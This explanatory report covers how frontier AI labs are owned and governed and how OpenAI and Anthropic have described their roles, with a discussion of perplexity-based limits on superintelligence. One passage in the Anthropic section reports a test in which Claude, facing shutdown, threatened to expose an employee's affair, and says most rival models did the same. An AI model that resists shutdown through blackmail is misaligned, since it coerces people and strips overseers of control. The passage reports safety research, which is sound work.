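# The role of frontier AI labs in society: what the labs have said, and the arguments over it

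## What is a frontier AI lab, and why is its place in society disputed?

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can answer a medical question, translate a contract and write software, although it wasn't built specifically for any of those jobs. The lab uses specialised chips to train the model on enormous quantities of text and other data until it can produce similar material. The lab then trains it further to behave as the company wants, which includes declining certain requests. The best-known products are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Labs also increasingly sell "agents", which are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision.

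Chips and data centres cost so much that few organisations can compete at the frontier, and most of those that do are private businesses. Their decisions about what to build, how fast to build it and who may use it affect people who had no say in them. Labs, governments and critics disagree about what kind of institution a lab is, and therefore about who should have final authority over it.

### Who controls the main labs

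OpenAI and Anthropic are independent in that neither has a parent company. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares; a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees its commercial company and holds a stake in it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, joined the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) calls it the first frontier AI company to list, but SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, had listed in June, so the claim is true only of companies that do little besides frontier AI.

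Anthropic is also under its founders' control on many questions. The seven founders own about 10% of the company. But according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, an entity they run has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects most of the board.

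The other large American labs are part of bigger companies. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet. Meta trains its models in-house, and Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, holds most of the shareholder votes. Elon Musk controls SpaceX and through it xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens Anthropic's share structure to Zuckerberg's and Musk's. Microsoft, long a major backer of OpenAI, also trains its own models. Ownership varies in the same way outside the United States. Alibaba's lab in China is part of a larger company, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek controls it, and Mistral in France is independent.

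A lab can be legally independent and still depend heavily on other companies. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google, and it must pay for much of its contracted capacity whether or not it uses it. OpenAI is in a similar position. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, both of which also supply it. The suppliers also need the labs as customers, so neither lab is simply a front for its investors. But a decision that a lab presents as its own may have to suit a company that is both its shareholder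 and its supplier.

### How large they have become

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's, because a company that sells shares to the American public is legally liable for false statements in its prospectus. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) is one of the newspaper articles that examine that document, and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) gives the company's later results. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Its figures come from press briefings, as in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), or from anonymous sources, as in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report.

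| Measure | Figure | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT users | more than 1.2 billion a week; more than 100 million paying | OpenAI's statement, early December 2026, in Mediasat |
| Anthropic customers | about 40 million, people and businesses together | Anthropic's disclosure at its listing, in Mediasat |
| OpenAI revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | an unnamed person in The Straits Times; Mediasat attributes a like figure to the finance chief, Sarah Friar |
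| Anthropic revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | company figure, in Israel National News |
| OpenAI annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | unnamed people, in Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI computing commitments | about $750 billion by the end of the decade | Hindustan Times, which names no source |
| Anthropic computing commitments | more than $500 billion over a decade | company filing, in CNA |
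| The same, on the widest count | up to $807 billion, some of it conditional | a New York Times tally, in The Indian Express |

These rows show fairly clearly that OpenAI reaches far more people and that Anthropic earns more money, most of it from businesses. They don't support an exact ranking, because the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, and a "customer" of Anthropic may be a firm with thousands of employees, while most of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* (2026) forecast that 30% of American internet users would use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, compared with 21.8% for Gemini and 5.4% for Claude. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), so a decision about ChatGPT's behaviour now affects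 roughly twelve times as many people as it did then.

It is much harder to say how far governments depend on the labs. OpenAI stated in February 2026 that governments, along with startups and larger firms, were building services on its platform. This is the company's own description of its customers, and it doesn't show how long a ministry would need to switch to another supplier or do without. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* traces the dependence back to the 1980s and 1990s, when many rich countries began to hand their computing to contractors and gradually lost the staff who could have judged the contractors' work. Its examples of the damage, such as the British Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system, don't involve frontier models, but they make it plausible that a state could come to rely on such a model without deciding to.

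### A refusal, and who has the right to make it

Labs decide what their models will refuse to answer. Suppose a lab with a billion users decides that its model will no longer tell anyone how much of a common medicine is fatal. With that many users, the decision would withhold the number from many people at risk of suicide who might have used it. It would also withhold it from many people with good reason to ask, such as a nurse checking a chart or a parent whose child has just emptied a bottle of tablets.

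*Power* is the ability to decide what happens to others, and the lab clearly has it here. When its staff change the model, everyone who uses it, in every country, loses the answer without a vote or a hearing. This power is limited because the nurse can open a rival chatbot or a pharmacology textbook, and EMARKETER's forecast suggests that at least one rival is nearly as familiar to Americans as ChatGPT. The lab's power grows as these alternatives disappear, for instance if the other labs adopt the same rule, or if the nurse's hospital has built its own software on the model and she has no other source available.

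*Authority* is a recognised right to decide, and power alone does not confer it. The most obvious source to propose is ownership. The lab owns the model and its users accept its terms, and a bookseller may likewise decline to stock a manual of poisons without consulting the town. This argument shows that the lab may refuse to answer. But the bookseller's refusal is tolerable largely because customers can go to other bookshops, so it is more doubtful that the argument also entitles the lab to decide what a billion people can easily find out.

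A statute could confer authority more directly, by ordering AI companies to withhold information about fatal doses or by naming a body to decide which questions are too dangerous. The consent of the people affected could perhaps confer it too, if someone found a credible way to ask them. Expertise is a weaker basis for authority than it looks. Lab staff may know better than anyone how people misuse a model, which is a good reason to listen to them, but that knowledge doesn't give them authority, just as a toxicologist can't close the local pharmacy because she knows more about poisons than the pharmacist. Oxford Political Review objects that governments blur the distinction between expertise and authority when they treat the heads of AI companies as impartial experts on products those companies sell. US senator Chuck Schumer called a closed meeting on AI rules in September 2023, and 13 of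 the 22 reported guests were technology chief executives.

*Accountability* means being obliged to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences. A lab that publishes its reasons for the refusal has explained itself, but it is accountable in this sense only if somebody can then make it change course or penalise it for a mistake. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in the Indian Express, argue that frontier AI companies lack this accountability, because citizens can neither see into them nor do much to influence them, whereas voters can remove a government and litigants can challenge a law. They ask why firms competing for capital still decide how fast to proceed if those firms themselves believe that their systems could have consequences for civilisation.

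Critics overstate how closed the companies are. Anthropic's prospectus runs to 335 pages and, according to The Indian Express, discloses that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The critics' argument that people who use the models have little influence over them is stronger. A nurse can read the prospectus, which is written for investors, but that gives her no say over what the model tells her.

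Inside the company, whoever controls the board could overrule the refusal. At Anthropic that means directors whom the trust elects, at least on paper, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together override the trust. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and users as such have no vote. Outside the company, a legislature could require the model to answer or forbid it to. A government can also apply pressure as a customer, within limits that courts set. The Information (2026) reported that in August 2026 an American judge ordered the Pentagon to rescind its blacklisting of Anthropic, finding that it was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the Trump administration. The billion users live under many governments. Each can bind the lab within its own territory, but none can speak for everyone the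 refusal affects, and in that respect the lab has a wider reach than any authority over it.

*Legitimacy* is the quality that makes an exercise of power rightful, and people use the word in two senses. In the normative sense, the refusal is legitimate if the lab is entitled to make it. In the descriptive sense, it is legitimate if the people subject to it accept it as rightful, which a survey could in principle measure. A rule can be legitimate in only one of these senses, because users might be content with a rule the lab had no right to make, or resent one it was entitled to make.

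Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, also distinguish between *input legitimacy*, which depends on who takes part in a decision, and *output legitimacy*, which depends on how good the results are. If deaths by poisoning fell after the refusal and few patients came to harm because they lacked the information, the lab could claim output legitimacy. It could claim input legitimacy only if patients, clinicians or their representatives had a real part in making the rule. Much of the dispute over the labs is about how far good results can make up for missing participation, and who gets to judge the results.

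### Five roles a lab might have

Most positions in the dispute assign a lab one of five roles. The roles overlap, and a lab may claim one but play another in practice, so it helps to ask who would make the final decision on the medicine question under each role.

An *ordinary company* sells a product under the same general law as everyone else. Its owners make the final decisions through the managers they appoint, and a user who dislikes being refused can go to another company. Courts intervene only if the company breaks a contract or a law that applies to businesses in general. The role fits best where there are many substitutes.

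In a *regulated industry*, the state writes rules specific to that industry, as it does for banks and drug manufacturers. The lab would still run its business and might still draft the refusal rule, but a regulator could tell the lab to narrow it, widen it or produce evidence that it works. The regulator would have the final say, subject to the courts and the legislature. How much control it has in practice depends on whether it understands the models well enough to disagree with the people who make them.

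A *self-appointed steward* claims a duty to humanity that goes beyond its owners and customers, and cites that duty as its reason for limiting itself. Anthropic's filing, as quoted in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A steward might keep the refusal in place even if it lost revenue, which an ordinary company would have less reason to do. The steward, or a body it designed, makes the final decision. Because the steward gave itself the duty, nobody outside can formally find that it has failed in it.

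A *private body with delegated public powers* makes binding decisions because a law gives it that job. In many countries, for example, professional bodies decide who may practise law or medicine. A legislature might likewise empower a council of AI companies to list the questions that every model must refuse, or authorise a single lab to decide who may have access to dangerous capabilities. The private body makes the day-to-day decisions, but the state can amend or withdraw its mandate, and a court can review whether the body kept within it. This mandate distinguishes delegation from stewardship, because a delegate can point to the people who gave it the job and who can take it away.

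As an *arm of the state*, a lab would do what a government directs, either because the government owns it or because it controls the lab so closely that ownership would be a formality. Officials would decide whether the model gives out information on fatal doses. Citizens could hold them to account as well as they can for the government's other decisions, which may be hardly at all in a country without free elections. Users abroad did not choose the company that makes these decisions now, and they would have no vote in the government that took over.

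## What has OpenAI said its role is, and how has that changed?

OpenAI's founders announced it in 2015 as a nonprofit research group, and it has published accounts of its purpose ever since. In 2018 it declared itself a kind of trustee for humanity. By the end of 2026 its leaders were describing it as one competitor among many that needs common rules. They have always said that advanced AI should benefit everyone, but what they promise to give up for that aim has changed a lot.

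### A research institute, then a trustee for humanity

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December of that year as a nonprofit whose work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders thought it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. They argued that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest, and they hoped OpenAI would become one. They said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Backers including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon's cloud business pledged $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. OpenAI had appointed itself a steward, but it had no products or users, so it had little power to account for.

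In the 2015 announcement, OpenAI's founders wrote that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", but the copy on OpenAI's website now ends at "as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the press release with the original wording on the day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. OpenAI's page gives no reason for the change, which may be a copying accident. Without "safely", the founders' commitment to wide distribution reads as unconditional.

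The OpenAI Charter of 2018 contains the company's strongest claim about whom it serves: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI added that it would need substantial resources, but would always work to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. A fiduciary is legally obliged to put another person's interests first, as a trustee must when managing a child's money. If the trustee misuses the money, someone can sue on the child's behalf. Humanity did not appoint OpenAI and cannot sue it for breaking the Charter, so the pledge was only a statement of how the company meant to behave.

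In the Charter, OpenAI also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to fulfill its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's effects.

OpenAI also made a promise meant to limit that race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was an unusual promise for a company to make, but OpenAI itself would judge how close the rival was and whether it was careful enough to deserve help. The promise would not have applied to a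 reckless rival, which is the kind most worth worrying about.

OpenAI then decided it would need billions of dollars and created a "capped-profit" company to raise them. By May 2023, six months after it launched ChatGPT, its leaders were asking for outside control. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They suggested that the leading developers coordinate, either within a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This authority would inspect any AI project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of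 its requirements, and individual countries could then impose them.

The three men wanted to spare models below the threshold from licences and audits, and they placed the systems of 2023 below it, so the authority would not have regulated anything OpenAI was then selling. Still, this is the most modest role OpenAI has proposed for itself, as part of a regulated industry under an international inspector. They also wrote that people around the world should democratically decide on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. They argued for carrying on in the meantime because stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

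### The Charter and the 2026 principles compared

Eight years after the Charter, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for the company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, April 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | AGI should benefit all of humanity; helping others to achieve this also counts as success | AGI should benefit all of humanity | Kept, without the second half |
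| Duty | A primary fiduciary duty to humanity | A responsibility to build and deploy AI in a way that minimises harm | Softened |
| Concentrated power | Avoid uses that unduly concentrate power | Resist concentration, give everyone access, and settle key decisions democratically | Kept and enlarged |
| A careful rival near AGI | Stop competing and start assisting | Expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" | Dropped, with a loose substitute |
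| Safety | Do the research needed to make AGI safe and spread it across the field | Make safe systems, continue alignment work and build defences across society | Kept, with more of the work shared |
| Technical leadership | Stay at the cutting edge in order to influence AGI's effects | No such clause; buy computing power to make AI cheap and widespread | New reason for growth |
| Openness | Publish less research over time but share more on safety, policy and standards | Be transparent about when, how and why the principles change | Narrowed |
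| Changing course | No separate clause | Update positions; perhaps trade some empowerment for resilience | New |

The promise to step aside for a rival is the largest omission from Altman's new text. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. This goes slightly too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026 with the promise in it. The closest thing in the new text is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects on serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Under this wording OpenAI would help to fix the problem and then continue its own attempt, which it would have abandoned under the Charter.

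OpenAI could fairly defend dropping the clause. The clause suits a world in which one careful project is well ahead, and in 2026 several labs are close together. OpenAI also has to repay investors and meet roughly $750 billion of computing commitments, and it is hard to see how it could do so while working for a rival such as Anthropic. But Altman did not make this defence. He promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, but the text containing that promise does not mention the dropped clause.

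The fiduciary duty is missing too. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found a similar loss in the company's filings, where the 2024 version cut the mission to a single sentence without the word "safely". Altman still wrote in April that OpenAI must make safe systems and continue its work on alignment, meaning the effort to make AI do what people intend, so these changes don't show that the company has stopped treating safety as its job. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, a reposted press article, better describes the change as a move from commitments for OpenAI to suggestions for everyone. Altman asks governments to consider new economic models and society to adjust to each new level of capability. A single company can't do some of this alone, such as protecting a whole population against a new pathogen,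 but it's harder to hold one company to a duty it shares with everybody.

Desmarais also sees a declining interest in AGI. The abbreviation appears a dozen times in the Charter and only twice in the April text. But by November Altman was writing about systems beyond AGI, so the company had hardly become less ambitious.

In June, OpenAI (2026) turned the principles into a public policy agenda. It asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones. It backed state laws on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but wanted a comprehensive federal framework, once one exists, to override state laws on the same frontier risks. By asking for compulsory evaluation, OpenAI was accepting part of the role of a regulated company. Internationally, it asked for less than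 in 2023, when it had proposed an authority that would inspect projects and restrict deployment. It now thought policymakers should begin to consider "international governance bodies that facilitate coordination".

### Access to a model and control over it

Altman's central claim in April is that either a small handful of companies will use and control superintelligence, or people will hold power in a decentralised way. He says OpenAI wants the second. Earlier that month, Desmarais reports, he had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. The principle of democratization therefore holds that everyone should have access to AI, and that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about it, so that they are "not just made by AI labs".

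Access gives people some power. A tenant who can have a model explain her lease for free is in a better position against her landlord, and a superintelligent model that only OpenAI's staff could use would be more worrying than one available to all. But OpenAI can still change the model's answers, raise its price or retire it. Each new user adds to the number of people OpenAI's decisions affect, so wide access to one firm's product can increase the firm's power as well as its users'.

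The tenant would have firmer control if she could keep the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and run it on her own machines. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early model, and calls the worry misplaced in retrospect, but he doesn't promise to release the weights of its successors. He also uses his case for universal prosperity to justify buying huge amounts of computing power, building data centres around the world and bringing more of the supply chain inside the company. This may well make AI cheaper for the tenant, but it also gives OpenAI control over more of the supply.

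The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that the April text leaves out the possibility of many competing providers. Altman offers a choice between control by a few companies and access for everybody, which lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a means of decentralisation. Democratic decisions would meet this objection if Altman had said how they would be made, but he didn't. His statement that labs should not decide alone is also weaker than the hope in 2023 that people around the world would decide. The Decoder also asks how the democratic principle fits with the millions that AI labs are putting into super PACs, American political funds that may spend without limit on elections. It reads Altman's statement partly as a jab at Anthropic, whose red lines had annoyed the Pentagon. If that is right, his appeal to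 democracy was also an argument that a lab should defer to its government.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman write that many companies should be able to succeed, and that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". This answers The Decoder's point as a statement of what OpenAI wants, but much less well as an account of who would have control. Competition gives users some influence over a lab, because they can leave, and gives rival labs reason to expose each other's failings. But frontier models are so expensive that the "many companies" could turn out to be the same small handful that Altman warned of in April, now competing with each other. Users could then choose between labs but would still have no part in making any lab's rules.

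### Dean Ball's two essays

OpenAI's website also carries a stricter standard, though not in OpenAI's name. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) announced that Ball, a co-author of the White House AI Action Plan, would join the company in July. His team studies how a free society should change to preserve individual rights once AI transforms it. Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) opened the team's blog on 20 August, and he sent the same essay to his newsletter readers as "These Parchment Barriers". In both places he states that the views are his own, not OpenAI's.

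Ball starts from the fact that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to follow orders, officials to administer, and workers to produce what the state taxes, so even a powerful government has had to bargain with its population. If machines can do the policing and data centres can produce the revenue, the government no longer needs to bargain, and people could keep their vote but lose almost all their leverage.

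James Madison used the phrase "parchment barriers" for written limits on power, which he thought were not enough to prevent tyranny. Like Madison, Ball wants different holders of power to check one another. He wants individuals to have broad control over the tools they use, but he rejects the most radical decentralisation because it might let any malicious individual harm thousands of people. "No one company or oligopoly", he writes, should control the economy or the basic architecture of society. A market with a few competing labs could fail this test, although it would satisfy much of what Altman and Brockman say about competition. Ball's argument also fits his employer's history. The Charter's promise to assist a rival was a parchment barrier, since no outside body was responsible for enforcing it and Altman could leave it out of the next set of principles without comment.

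In *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, Ball asks how people might lose control without anyone seizing it. Suppose a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people do, even people who use AI. Human managers then only slow the company down, and its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing. If the same happens across the economy, competition pushes people out of directing commerce. Ball thinks that much of the AI industry expects something like this but seldom says so openly. The essay again carries a note that the views are the author's.

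OpenAI executive Dean Ball rejects a future in which AI sidelines humans, and he doubts that it is inevitable. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his main evidence, which is that if people who held this view five or ten years ago had been told what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is a good reason to distrust their timing, but it doesn't rule out a slower displacement. Ball granted that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous companies begin to beat human ones, many foundational tenets of liberalism may have to go.

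The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical student reply, says Ball's remedy is to restrict knowledge of AI to a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, and pay them to behave. According to The Crimson, Ball's remark about liberalism was conditional, so the reply probably mistakes a fallback for his main proposal. Its underlying worry is still reasonable. A government could more easily stop companies from handing control to machines if it had only a few AI suppliers to watch, but those suppliers would be the oligopoly that Ball wants to prevent.

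Ball's second essay also complicates the November text's case for competition. Competition may keep any one lab from dominating the others while still pushing all of them, and their customers, to take people out of decisions.

### Limits on superintelligence, and who would set them

Altman's statements on human control became stricter over the year. In November 2025, OpenAI held that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it, which would still have allowed a lab to build one (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). In September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should not even train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). That month he also told staff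 that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with rivals (Exame, 2026, *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI*). In early November he wrote on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this should ultimately constrain progress.

The text of 30 November turns the idea into two proposed principles. The first is to limit how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman want such limits even for perfectly aligned systems, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The second is that labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning whether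 people can still follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works.

They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. Like the Charter's promise, this is a promise that OpenAI would give up its own attempt to build the technology under a condition that OpenAI itself would judge. Only the Charter attached a rough probability and a date to its condition.

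Altman and Brockman favour setting the thresholds by *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To score it, testers take text that it did not see in training, record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average −ln *p* over the text. This average is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

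OpenAI published its own scores, measured on held-out parts of its internal code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the log-perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A limit just above 0.7 would hold back abilities that nobody can yet name. That could be sensible caution, but any exact number would be hard to justify.

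In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the disclosure but points out that the score covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart, because nearly all of the improvement came from later training. A lab could have stayed within a perplexity limit throughout that period and still produced a far more capable model. That gain would have had to be detected by the "other evaluations", which means that much of the scheme depends on tests that Altman and Brockman do not specify.

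Comparing labs would also be difficult. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that they train on different mixtures of data and divide text into tokens differently. They would also need a common test text, since OpenAI's is its own private code. Pachocki concedes several of these weaknesses, including that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks. A score of 0.76 also does not show how far a model is above or below a person, the quantity the first principle is supposed to limit.

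In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested tracking computing power and energy. A researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, quoted by Mowshowitz and speaking in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better guide than computing power alone, because labs keep getting more out of the same amount of computing power. However, an inspector needs access to a model to measure its perplexity, whereas a data centre's electricity use can be estimated from outside. OpenAI's preference for perplexity therefore makes independent inspection more necessary, but the November text doesn't provide for any.

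Altman and Brockman write that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman repeats that society will soon have to decide, and calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. But he and Brockman give developers the practical work of establishing the standards together. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that in Pachocki's version the developers also commit not to cross the limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

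An agreement among labs might still be useful. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether others work to comparable standards, and that its pause in September hurt it competitively. Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious. But labs that wrote and enforced those rules themselves would still be self-appointed stewards, acting as a group. Competition would also do nothing to disperse power over what may be the most important decision of all, because the rules would bind every supplier.

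For society to answer the question, some body with a public mandate would have to set the limits or at least approve them. OpenAI's June agenda proposes that CAISI evaluate models, but not that it set limits on them. Pachocki went further in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026. According to a summary by AInauten, a news aggregator, he argued that commitments such as OpenAI's own safety framework should become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Twelve weeks later, Altman and Brockman proposed their limits without saying who would enforce them.

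## What has Anthropic said its role is?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, oversaw research at OpenAI under Altman until he left with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, to start the company, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. They wanted to develop AI more safely, so from the beginning they have had to explain why they are building something they consider so dangerous. Their explanation has changed little, but Anthropic now wants governments to decide far more than it once wanted them to, and it has withdrawn its best-known promise to restrain itself.

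### The founding argument

Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that sets out how the model should act and why. There the company calls its position "peculiar", because it thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and develops it anyway. It describes this as a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than people who care less about safety. It also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic's earlier *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that researchers also need frontier models to study the dangers that only such models pose.

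The argument rests on four premises:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. The risk depends heavily on how developers build it.
3. A developer at the frontier can make its competitors more careful too.
4. Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would otherwise take its place, and will remain so.

The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is weaker now that Anthropic is a leader than it was in 2021, when Anthropic had no product and OpenAI and Google would have carried on without it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in Alberto's newsletter, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, Anthropic's withdrawal would remove one of the two companies that set the pace, and powerful AI might well arrive later. Amodei has been asking the industry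 since September to slow down, so he treats the date as something people can change. He still fears that authoritarian states would build it first, which is a reason to keep a lead over China but doesn't settle how large the lead must be. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the premise that the odds of disaster depend on how developers build AI, rather than being fixed. For example, whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer adds, and whether people lose control of it depends partly on how well the developer can see what is going on inside it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei also needs the stronger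 claim that competent work and moderate caution can make far more powerful AI acceptably safe, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If nobody yet knows how to control such a system, a careful developer could fail as badly as a careless one.

Amodei calls Anthropic's influence on its competitors a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and responsible practices attract staff and customers whom its rivals also want. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few of these messages the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it has some independent support. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces parts of the AI laws of California, New York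 and the European Union to safety frameworks like the one Anthropic published in 2023. OpenAI also quickly matched Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, however, the labs have not given those evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

It is hardest to check whether Anthropic is more careful than its likely replacements. In November 2025 about 60 of its research teams were working on threats, safeguards and economic effects, CBS News reported, but most major AI companies had teams like the one that tests Claude for dangerous abilities. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company that was about to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal an employee's affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic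 disclosed this, and said that almost all the rival models it tested had done the same and that Claude stopped after some changes. The disclosure is good evidence of candour, but the experiment also shows that a company that took more care than most had still produced a model with the same fault as its rivals'. When CBS asked Amodei about the charge that Anthropic's approach is "safety theater", he answered that people can verify some of its work now and that the rest will depend on the future.

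### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

The most serious objection to the founding argument is that a new competitor makes everybody hurry, however careful it is. Anthropic took this seriously early on. In *Core Views*, it disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It offered Claude to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This policy of following closely behind the leaders gave rivals little reason to speed up.

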